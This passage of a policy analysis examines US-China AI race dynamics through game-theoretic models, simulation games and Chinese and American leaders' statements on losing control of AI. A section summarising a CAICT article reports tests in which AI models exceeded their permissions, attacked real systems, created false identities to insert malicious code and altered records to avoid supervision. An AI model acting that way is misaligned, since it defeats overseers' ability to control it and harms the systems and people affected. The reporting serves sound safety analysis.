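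Tan argues that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, which produces a trust dilemma, describes countries that have not yet started to race. In his own model the race is already under way, and he treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". The Lowy Institute article makes the same assumption about Washington and Beijing, supposing that both understand the danger but are more afraid of the other getting there first. The two models differ on what each government should expect the other to do, and the cancellation effect does not show which expectation is correct.

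Tan's argument depends heavily on that expectation, as his discussion of inspection shows. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that the rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader would put safety first even inside the suicide region. He expects this restraint to end when one country gets close, because the other might then deploy whatever it had ready. His argument is therefore much more persuasive for the last stage of a race than for the years before it, although a government that foresaw a final sprint would want to prepare for one.

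As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. But both countries would also have accelerated if their leaders had not believed the experts.

A small game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) helps show what the cancellation effect removes. Each of two players either always develops safely or never does. Disaster ruins only the player who took the risk, and unsafe players receive their payoffs only if they avoid it. Two safe players get a payoff of 59 each, and two unsafe players get 68 each. If only one is unsafe, that player gets 121.6 and the safe one gets 5.4. Mutual safety becomes stable when the risk of disaster is above about 51 per cent. Above about 92 per cent, a player does better to be safe even if the other is not.

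If a disaster instead ruined both players, and two unsafe players were no more dangerous than one, the safe player's 5.4 would shrink in the same proportion as the 68. Matching an unsafe rival would then pay at any risk short of certainty, so the 92 per cent limit would disappear. The 51 per cent limit would stay, because two safe players face no disaster. The 92 per cent limit would return if the second unsafe player added a separate risk of its own. Tan's model and the RAND model both leave out this possibility.

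### Slowing down to buy time

In Tan's model, countries choose once between deploying and waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two rivals can change speed whenever they like. These rivals are firms that care only about profit, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In the model, safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, on a scale where AI development has a top speed of 1. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and a wider gap never makes it less likely. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and fall at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as attractive as it is under the model's changing risk.

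| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | racing only |
| Between the two limits | racing or keeping pace with safety research |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | keeping pace, but not permanent racing |

With α at 2, β at 1 and safety research moving at half the top speed of development, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Shared ruin affects the leader's choice here because the firm that is ahead controls when the danger begins. By slowing to the speed of safety research, it removes the risk until its rival catches up. If the hazard is high enough, that safe interval is worth more than the lead it gives up, even against a rival that never slows down. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9, just under the upper limit, in which the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races, but for a gain of less than 2 per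 cent. When the firms are level, which is closer to the situation Tan describes, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the other keeps pushing ahead.

Secrecy weakens this result. If firms keep new models private for a while before release, each learns late that the other has sped up. When the hazard is moderate, restraint survives only if the delay is short. When the hazard is high, restraint can survive any delay, but it also becomes stable again for both firms to race.

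Even a government with no rival to fear might deploy too early, because it would count only its own losses. In the example above, Tan's formulas give a survival threshold of about 256 for one country, but about 506 for the two countries' joint interest. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this neglect from the contest for the prize. An agreement that removed the contest would not by itself make a government count the other country's losses.

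### When each side trusts its own engineers more

So far both countries have had the same chance of keeping control. Tan then supposes that each thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. With *S* at zero, the gain from leading instead of following becomes

π(own) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (π(own) − π(rival))

The last term is the saviour premium, the extra reason to race for a side that thinks its own AI would be safer. It damages the claim more than the cancellation effect does, because *D* now favours racing instead of dropping out.

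Suppose each government thinks its own engineers have an 80 per cent chance of keeping control and the rival's engineers have a 60 per cent chance. If *D* is 1,000, the saviour premium is 200, on top of the 75 that leading was worth before. The preemption threshold falls below zero, so a government would rather lead than follow even if the technology were worthless. If *D* is 10,000, the premium is 2,000. Both governments can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about whose engineers are better.

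Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has argued for staying at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards, and Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors. Tan also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has called American-led AGI a hedge against authoritarian alternatives, though his worry is mostly about who would control an obedient system. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026 and that Altman and Musk voiced support. So a person can be confident in their own safety record and still *ask* for a mutual slowdown.

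A government with such confidence still has no reason to deploy if its rival is holding back, since in the example it would get −125 by deploying and zero by waiting. But to wait, it needs more trust than before that its rival will hold back too, because it expects a worse disaster if it waits and its rival deploys.

| Cost of ruin (*D*) | Leader expects | Follower expects | Saviour premium | Required trust |
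|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −25 | −200 | 100 | 88% |
| 1,000 | −125 | −400 | 200 | 69% |
| 10,000 | −1,925 | −4,000 | 2,000 | 52% |

Greater fear still lowers the required trust, but never below (π(own) − π(rival)) / (1 − π(rival)), which is 50 per cent here and zero when π(own) equals π(rival). Fear can therefore restrain a government only if its trust in its rival is above this floor. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival will hold back deploys when *D* is 1,000 and waits when *D* is 10,000. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance, it deploys in both cases, and its advantage from deploying rises from 115 to 475, so greater fear speeds up the race.

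A country that hurries because it expects to be safer than its rival can also lose that advantage by hurrying. Tan assumes that the chance of control is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the number of years of research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.2, eight years of research give an 80 per cent chance of control, but four and a half years give only 59 per cent. A country that had to deploy that early to beat its rival would be no safer than the rival. If the rival hurries in response, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect, the first country has also caused some of the danger on the rival's side.

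A government could also give its safety methods to its rival. In the example, raising the rival's chance of control from 60 to 80 per cent would improve the follower's expected result from −400 to −200. That gain of 200 is larger than the leader's entire expected prize of 80. But a government that feared defeat as well as ruin would hesitate, because the same methods would help the rival build an AI that obeyed the rival.

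### What would bring the two estimates together

The saviour premium disappears if both governments agree on how safe each side's AI is, even if they agree that both are unsafe. Each side is likely to distrust the other's reports, so the evidence would probably have to come from tests that both accept. Tan proposes independent third-party audits and requirements for interpretability (methods of reading what happens inside an AI system) to show how close a rival is to deployment. These could also show whether the rival's engineers are as careless as the other side supposes. Similar spending on safety would help too, since Tan's model returns to the case of equal confidence if both countries invest equally.

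Tan predicts that "warning shots", accidents well short of extinction, will not slow the race, even though a disaster might change the estimates faster than an audit would. His examples are a trading program that causes a global financial crash, a power-grid system that cuts off hospitals to balance its load, and terrorists who use a public AI model to design a pathogen. Such an event would raise estimates of *D*, which has no effect on the race when the two sides are equally confident and accelerates it when they are not. He makes an exception for a disaster severe enough to bring in new rules on liability or on sharing the prize.

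But an accident is also evidence about π. If an American system escaped its engineers' control, Washington would have reason to lower its opinion of American safety, and the premium would shrink, though the same accident in China could enlarge it. In the example, if both governments cut their estimates from 80 to 50 per cent, the trust required would fall from 38 to 9 per cent. Each would also know that the other had seen the accident, which might correct a mistaken belief about what the other believes. A government certain that its rival would deploy would be much harder to persuade, because in the example following is then better than leading only when π is below 5 per cent.

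Tan's preferred remedies change the payoffs directly. Guaranteeing the loser a share of the benefits reduces the reason to come first, but in his example the share would have to be about 47 per cent. He also proposes that whoever deploys a system first put down a deposit, which is forfeited if the system lacks a safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice the cost of global ruin, which he admits nobody could pay, and the United States and China answer to no authority that could collect even a smaller one. *The IAEA Solution* models a more modest bargain, in which the trailing country gives up one line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Both sides can sometimes gain enough from the exchange to keep to it without outside enforcement.

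### What rivals know about each other

Inspection could raise trust, but it would also reveal each country's progress to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that such knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

Each team in the model has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1 but only half as bad when *e* is 0.5, so a lower *e* can also represent a greater fear of losing control relative to the fear of losing the race.

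The chances of disaster below come from putting two teams into their formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Fear of disaster reduces the danger in this model because a team can make its own AI safer, an option that Tan's countries lack once they face the choice of leading or following. But fear doesn't remove the danger once teams know their own skill. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks with safety if that skill is low. When both teams also know each other's skill, the danger comes from a close contest, because the leader can make its AI safer only in proportion to its lead. Adding teams usually increases the danger. When *e* is 1, μ is 2 and nobody knows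 any team's skill, the chance of disaster is zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a small lead may or may not decide the race. They call the importance of a small lead "decisiveness" and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. When decisiveness is low, knowing each other's capabilities makes countries race more safely, because those far apart in capability learn that they need not hurry, but when it is high, the same knowledge makes close rivals abandon safety.

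One of the historical cases is the race for long-range missiles. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 of these missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. It went on to build more than a thousand by 1965. Openness would have helped in that case, but after the public launch of the Sputnik satellite, the United States knew it was close behind and hurried to catch up. These cases are only loosely comparable with AI, because a missile programme does not become uncontrollable when its engineers rush.

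According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that has fallen behind avoids a risky technology if it is only moderately hostile or not very capable, unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues also contradict Tan on the effect of fear. In their model, a higher average cost of disaster makes the race safer or leaves its safety unchanged. But a country that faces a less cautious rival chooses less safety than it would against a rival as cautious as itself. They expect autocracies to be less cautious, an assumption they borrow from research on wartime casualties and do not test on AI. If it were true of China, the United States would respond by giving up some of the restraint that fear had produced.

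### People playing the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) offers some early evidence of how people behave in such a contest. It describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants play governments, such as the United States and China, and AI companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu. The game's three lead facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent party then questioned them about the patterns they remembered.

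In the games, the companies generally raced. They emphasised safety when talking to governments and often neglected it internally. Players usually formed an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the other from deploying AI. Theft of AI models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. There were agreements to slow down, usually after governments imposed them on companies, but players found it hard to trust these agreements and often deceived each other. Even so, good outcomes nearly always required cooperation.

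Teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so several shared the result. This counts against Tan's assumption that the loser gets nothing. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical. Such a guarantee would make losing less frightening and so lower the required trust, as sharing the prize does.

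The game is partly meant to teach players about catastrophic risks from AI, so they raced in a setting that drew their attention to the danger. That fits Tan's prediction better than the hope that awareness alone will stop a race. But the designers built the game around conditions resembling a race, and players lose nothing real when their simulated world ends. The facilitators' memories are some evidence of what tends to happen, but they are not a reliable measure of how often it happens or of what players believed when they chose to race.

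### Builders who feared their own bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, is a rare real case of builders who feared that their own device might destroy everyone. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. He privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The team's calculations showed that such an ignition was improbable, but Teller and his colleagues stayed worried until after the first test, Trinity, in July 1945.

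As in Tan's model, such a catastrophe would have hit both sides, killing Americans and Germans alike. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the decision to go ahead as trading safety for speed, and attribute it partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They add that the pressure grew as the technology became more predictable. Early estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range was narrow enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily to build one first.

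The atomic bomb's builders checked whether it could end mankind, found the danger remote and continued with some remaining doubt. Compton preferred Nazi slavery to the end of mankind, which suggests that he would have stopped if the danger had looked greater, but nobody knows whether the government would have. The physicists could calculate the danger before the test, whereas no comparable calculation exists for whether engineers could control a superintelligence.

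Fear of Germany explains the start of the atomic bomb project better than its end. In 1947 *Newsweek* quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who notes that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat had become apparent. Germany surrendered before the Trinity test, the first detonation of an atomic bomb.

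## What Chinese leaders and institutions have said about losing control of AI

How Beijing would behave in any of these models depends on how much its leaders fear losing control of AI. Chinese officials often talk about control, but they use the word for many things, including data privacy and freedom from foreign suppliers. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI must always remain under human control, which sounded much like the warnings of American researchers. Eleven days earlier, his Minister of State Security had published one of the most detailed Chinese accounts of AI's dangers. It listed six risks, and machines escaping human control was not one of them.

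### Whose words count

Xi leads both the Communist Party and the state, and his remarks set the official line. Ministers, newspapers and scholars then quote him and fill in the details. Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, did so in a text translated into English by David Cowhig (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Cowhig, 2026). Before discussing any risks, Chen sorts Xi's statements on AI into eight points. In the second, innovation is the "primary driving force" and security is the "baseline requirement".

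The ministries rank below Xi and the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who run the Party. Each ministry describes AI in terms of its own work. The Ministry of State Security catches spies and protects the Party, while the Foreign Ministry argues China's case to other governments. The committees that draft technical standards can be more precise about what might go wrong with an AI system, but they cannot commit the leadership to anything. State research institutes advise the ministries, and individual scholars speak mostly for themselves.

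The people with the least authority often write most freely about catastrophe. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains the Party's officials, published a plan for preventing an AI "Chernobyl accident". *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng, 2025) proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. The paper shows that scholars at a Party institution can discuss an AI disaster in print, but it is very weak evidence that anyone in the Politburo expects one.

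### The Chinese terms

Most of the discussion uses the Chinese terms *kekong* (可控), meaning "controllable", and *shikong* (失控), meaning "loss of control" or "out of control". Officials usually pair *kekong* with *anquan* (安全), which means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. Chinese has no everyday way to distinguish these two meanings, so an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security", and the choice can make the same document look like a warning about unreliable machines or about foreign spies.

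Chinese calls for "controllable" AI predate the current alarm. *新一代人工智能治理原则*, issued by the national expert committee 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 in June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, lists eight principles, including *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"), fairness, privacy and open collaboration. Chinese officials have also long used the phrase for computer equipment that foreign suppliers cannot use for spying or cut off. An official who asks for controllable AI may therefore want a system that obeys its operators, or chips and software that the United States cannot withhold.

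*Shikong* is closer to the English "loss of control", but it does not specify who has lost control of what, so the Tsinghua glossary could extend it to an obedient AI that helps terrorists.

State media do little to clarify what losing control of AI means. After Xi mentioned loss of control in a speech in July 2026, Xinhua, the state news agency, explained his remarks in *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026). The article begins with machines that "think autonomously", but the dangers it then names are biased algorithms, feeds that confine people to a narrow range of information, and the abuse of personal data. Xinhua then writes that China is working to stop out-of-control AI from turning against human welfare, which could refer to a superintelligence or a badly designed credit-scoring program. The article states more clearly that controllability does not mean putting shackles on AI development.

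The phrase "always under human control" at least specifies who should be in control, though not of what kind of AI.

### From the 2023 initiative to the White House

Xi announced China's main diplomatic proposal on AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2023), in October 2023. It describes AI's risks as "unpredictable" and says that governing AI "bears on the future of humanity". It asks developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control, the phrase Xi used in Washington three years later. Much of the initiative concerns relations between states, including the principles that countries should not use a lead in AI to manipulate opinion or interfere in another country's politics, and that all countries have an equal right to develop the technology. The initiative does not describe what would happen if people lost control of AI.

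In September 2024, TC260, a committee that drafts China's national cybersecurity standards, published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee wrote that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. Few Western governments have described this risk so bluntly in an official document. But the committee placed it last in a list of ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order.

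The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the principles of the whole framework. The committee linked loss of control to threats to human survival and development. This comes closer than anything Xi has said publicly to the belief that an uncontrolled AI would ruin its own builder, since a system that threatened humanity would threaten China too. The framework is guidance, however, and the technical experts and regulators who wrote it do not decide whether China races.

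Senior leaders spoke in more general terms. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo's Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI could be a cave of treasures or a Pandora's box. He compared it to a car on a motorway, whose driver cannot accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work. In almost everything they have said since, Chinese leaders have likewise treated safety as a way to develop AI quickly.

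Xi led a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. He told his colleagues that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, as quoted by the scholar Zhang Xin in *如何牢牢掌握AI治理主动权*. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. According to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), he also called for nationwide mobilisation of resources, self-reliance and an emphasis on practical applications. Because the audience was the Party's own leadership, the session is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreigners, although the Party chose which remarks to publish.

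Some of that wording dates from 2018, when Xi told the Politburo to study and prevent AI's potential risks. *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), a People's Daily essay on national security, still quotes the line.

Xi made his most explicit public reference to losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, official English translation). In the same speech, he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

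The Chinese original of that last remark is a little stronger. In *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (Xi 2026), Xi says that "the faster AI advances, the more promptly we must improve measures against *shikong*". This ties the danger to the speed of progress more closely than the English version does. Xi calls for faster work on safeguards but does not suggest slowing AI progress, and in the same speech he compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

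*Shikong* occurs only once in the speech, and Xi does not explain it or mention superintelligence. His reference to AI's "inherent and secondary" risks is the one sign that he or his speechwriters had more in mind than biased algorithms. The phrase matches how TC260 sorts risks in the second version of its framework. The drafters had probably read the framework, including its passages on losing control, but that does not show whether Xi takes those passages seriously.

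At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) quotes a similar sentence from the Chinese summary of Xi's private talks with Trump. But Xi proposes that the two countries jointly prevent only the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which means harm by people using a system that obeys them. The next sentence mentions human control as a general duty, with no proposal for how to secure it. Xi repeated his call for human control in Shenzhen in November, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

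### The Minister of State Security's six risks

Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine published by the internet regulator. Cowhig translates the start of its title as "Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence". Some of the American press took it as a warning about AI that nobody controls. *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that China's spy chief had warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control".

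The Chinese text of Chen's six risks, which the financial news site JRJ reprinted as *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), describes a different danger from an uncontrolled AI bringing down the government that built it. If Chen had written that he expected this, it would be the best available evidence of shared fear on the Chinese side, because he is one of the country's most powerful security officials.

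| Risk in Chen's list | Who or what causes the harm | Chen's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | deepfakes and automated accounts that spread political rumours and stir up hostility |
| Cyberattack | some countries and organisations | American models that find software flaws in bulk, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber |
| Espionage and leaks | foreign intelligence agencies and careless Chinese users | AI profiling of citizens, and sensitive data that users enter into foreign AI products |
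| Unequal development | countries with a technological lead, meaning mainly the United States | blacklists of companies, export controls and closed software |
| Social governance | opaque algorithms, corrupted data and outdated laws | bias, misuse of personal information and unclear responsibility for automated decisions |
| Warfare | armed forces with better algorithms | AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran |

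*Shikong* does not appear in this list. Five of the six risks come from people or governments, nearly all of them foreign. Only the fifth, on social governance, comes mainly from the technology, and there Chen worries about who is responsible for an automated decision. He does not suggest that the system might resist correction. He comes near the subject again under espionage, where he mentions the popular open-source agents that Chinese users call "lobsters". These are AI programs that can act on a computer for their user. Chen warns that outsiders can remotely take over the agents' access to a device, so that the agents follow an outsider's instructions instead of the user's.

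On cyberattacks, Chen describes a new stage in which attack and defence are fully automatic and AI fights AI. Such a conflict could escape anyone's control, but Chen's concern is that automation makes an enemy's attacks cheaper and easier. He says that certain countries and organisations now have these abilities, and that they endanger China's critical infrastructure.

Chen fears for Party rule. Fake videos and invented news, he writes, directly threaten China's political, institutional and ideological security. He puts this danger first and introduces it with figures on how widely AI is already used in China. It had more than 500 million users by June 2026, and models there process over 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) every day. In his account, the threat comes from enemies using AI against the Party, and none of the six risks involves an AI acting for itself.

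Several journalists read Chen's warning the same way. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, noted in *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* that Chen seemed more concerned with foreign subversion than with the runaway AI that worried Americans. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that he viewed the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

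According to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, Chen's remedies for those dangers start with Party leadership over AI, followed by better coordination between agencies, a national platform for supervising AI security, and early warning of new risks. He also wants more research on chips, software and the basic science of AI, and more shared data and computing power. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he asks for laws that cover AI from research to use and opposes "hegemonism and technological barriers".

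A government that followed this advice would supervise AI more closely but also build it faster. China would need its own AI to find software flaws before American hacking software does, and its own chips in case of an American embargo. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026) reports that Kyle Chan, who studies China at the Brookings Institution in Washington, read the article as a call by Chen for Beijing to move more quickly in using AI to find vulnerabilities and defend itself. In the models, a country with this kind of fear has more to lose if it loses the race.

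Still, Chen's silence about runaway AI is weaker evidence of the leadership's views than it might seem. His job is to catch spies, so he would write about them whatever the Politburo thought of superintelligence. He also asks for research into the potential risks of new technologies, which could include autonomous AI. But he was writing two months after Xi had spoken of *shikong* in Shanghai, and his article draws heavily on Xi's statements. If officials had understood Xi's remark as a warning that AI could overthrow its makers, it is odd that the minister responsible for protecting the Party left that danger out of his six risks.

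### A state institute on models that overstep

A milder form of the fear missing from Chen's list appears in *AI越界警示* (2026), an article that Xinhua's daily newspaper published six weeks later. Its author, Hu Naying, is deputy head of safety governance at the AI institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. Hu describes recent tests in which AI models broke out of their assigned tasks and got into real computer systems. Some faked identities or altered records to avoid supervision.

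Hu calls this *xingwei yuejie*, or "behaviour that oversteps its bounds". It may start when a person manipulates the model or an engineer sets up a test badly, but the model may also find a forbidden route by itself to finish its task. In one case, a model inferred that its target was probably a real system, but reasoned that this was part of the test and carried on. Another model created false identities to get malicious code into a real open-source project, and changed its activity records when people questioned it.

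CAICT researchers repeated some of the tests described in foreign reports of such behaviour. They found that, under particular conditions, several leading models exceeded their permissions and attacked real systems, and that a model might widen the scope of its actions when something blocked its goal. A Chinese state institute therefore has its own evidence that AI can disregard limits without anyone telling it to.

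Hu cautions that the incidents do not prove that AI is generally out of control, let alone conscious. Some of the tests were run with the safeguards that protect ordinary users switched off, so the results do not carry over directly to everyday products. Hu adds that deceptive behaviour can do real harm, even though it does not show that a model has human-like intentions. Hu expects the danger to grow as companies connect AI to finance, energy and robots.

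Hu gives causes similar to those in Western research on misaligned AI. Developers reward models for completing tasks without looking closely enough at how the models do it, so models learn to exploit loopholes. A model may also identify a risk and go ahead anyway. Hu criticises developers for writing "do not go online" in a model's instructions instead of cutting its network connection.

Hu wants independent tests of highly autonomous models before release, and new tests whenever a developer gives a model more tools or permissions. Hu also wants people to approve any action that involves money, important data or industrial machinery, and to be able to stop a task and withdraw the model's access. The article suggests that countries could share test methods and run joint evaluations. These measures would make a system easier to correct or shut down. But Hu does not say that a laboratory should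 ever stop training a more capable model, or discuss what would happen if a model became too capable for these measures to work. The article therefore supports a fear that AI could escape control in particular cases, but does not extend that fear to a superintelligence that defeats its builder.

Other Chinese writers mention loss of control only in passing. Zhang's article on AI governance lists "even technological loss of control" after biased algorithms, data abuse, privacy leaks, deepfakes, lost jobs and ethical lapses. Zhang then says that Western countries make AI's security risks worse by using technology blockades to hold China back.

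### "Fearmongering"

Chinese officials reacted angrily when Americans voiced the same fear more loudly. In September 2026, an American researcher's warning about AI and Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace set off a public debate. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said the American approach would disrupt global AI governance. At a press conference on 14 September, the ministry's spokesman Guo Jiakun called for AI development that was open, inclusive and beneficial to all, according to Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026).

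*Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, went further. Its editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War manual" aimed at China and said it was written to keep the United States dominant through technological barriers and a monopoly on regulation. The accusation had some basis. *Exame* notes that Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and for action against Chinese laboratories that copy American models.

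The Chinese reaction is much better evidence of how Beijing interprets American warnings than of whether it thinks superintelligence is safe. A government could believe in the danger and still reject a proposal that would leave it permanently behind. An official who shared Amodei's fear could have welcomed the warning and refused the export controls, but the Foreign Ministry and *Global Times* treated the warning itself as a competitive move.

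### How sincere is the concern?

One reason to treat Chinese safety language as diplomacy is that it appears alongside objections to American policy. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asks for human control of AI and, in the same paragraph, tells other countries to stop "overstretching the national security concept", which is how Beijing describes American export controls. China also presents itself as applying AI to its economy while American companies pursue more powerful systems. The Los Angeles Times observes that this lets Chinese diplomats blame the United States for the most dangerous advances, although American officials say they have evidence of Chinese attempts to steal or replicate the best American models.

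Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with foreign powers. According to World Journal, he said in comments on Chen's article before the September summit that China would never trade its political security or its control over data for an international safety agreement. His reading fits Chen's text well but fits the TC260 framework less well, because an AI that tries to seize control from humans is a danger to every country.

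Chan told the Los Angeles Times that China was becoming more worried about loss of control and was watching American accidents "very closely", citing the July 2026 attack in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. He added that the subject was appearing more often in official speeches and documents. The record since 2023 supports him on that point, including the framework's second version, Xi's remark in Shanghai and Hu's article.

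An unnamed American official went further, telling the same newspaper that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government about the growing risks. After Xi spoke at the White House, the newspaper again cited an American official, who said Xi's remarks showed growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. These officials may have had intelligence that outsiders lack. But Trump's advisers were divided over whether to negotiate with China, and an official who favoured talks would have had a reason to describe Beijing as frightened. Chen's article is also mostly about foreign enemies, so private thinking that resembled it would be too.

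Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, accepts that the Chinese Communist Party would not want an uncontrollable AI to undermine its rule. But he calls it a "huge leap" to conclude that Beijing would seek a negotiated solution, especially while it thinks it is behind. Leaders in that position might prefer to control their own AI more tightly and catch up. If so, their fear could be sincere and still have no effect on the race.

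Chan, by contrast, thinks China has become more willing to discuss an agreement *as* it falls behind. A real halt would help the country that is behind even if it had little fear of losing control, so Chinese support for one would be weak evidence of fear. But Beijing has not called for a halt. When the heads of leading American laboratories asked for a slower pace, which might have helped China catch up, Chinese officials attacked the idea. A government that talked about safety only to slow its rival would probably have shown more interest.

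The documents written mainly for a Chinese audience are the most convincing evidence of sincerity. Diplomacy does not explain why Xi would raise unfamiliar risks with the Politburo, why a standards committee would write about AI seizing power, or why a state institute would test whether models attack real systems. These documents suggest that Chinese technical experts take loss of control seriously and that their language has reached Xi, but do not show that he regards it as more than one of many risks to manage while China moves ahead.

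### What the record supports

Measured against the five links in the claim, the Chinese statements are strongest on the second and weakest on the last two.

| Link | Support in Chinese statements |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is possible | Limited. TC260 imagines an AI that could compete with humans for power, but Xi's Shanghai speech does not mention one. |
| It may escape control | Good among technical bodies. Xi uses the words without explaining them. |
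| Its builder would lose too | Mostly by implication, from TC260's concern for human survival. Chen expects the threat to Party rule to come from enemies. |
| The other side thinks so | Little, and some evidence against it. Officials treat American warnings as a tactic. |
| Each can tell whether the other is holding back | Almost none. Hu proposes joint tests of models, which could not show whether a laboratory had stopped training new ones. |

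The gap at the fourth link may matter most, because even a frightened leader would race if he took American fear for a trick.

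## What American leaders have said about losing control of AI

The White House matters most for a race with China, because only the president can settle terms with Xi. In September 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax. Chinese officials who think American warnings are a trick can quote him. Members of Congress and their advisers have proposed both a crash programme to build AI as capable as people and prison sentences for anyone who builds it. The heads of the laboratories say they fear the AI they are building, and some also say the United States must stay ahead in building it.

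### From Biden to Trump

Joe Biden's administration included loss of control in federal policy, usually listing it after other dangers. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government. It described three ways such models might threaten national security. They might help amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade "human control or oversight" through deception.

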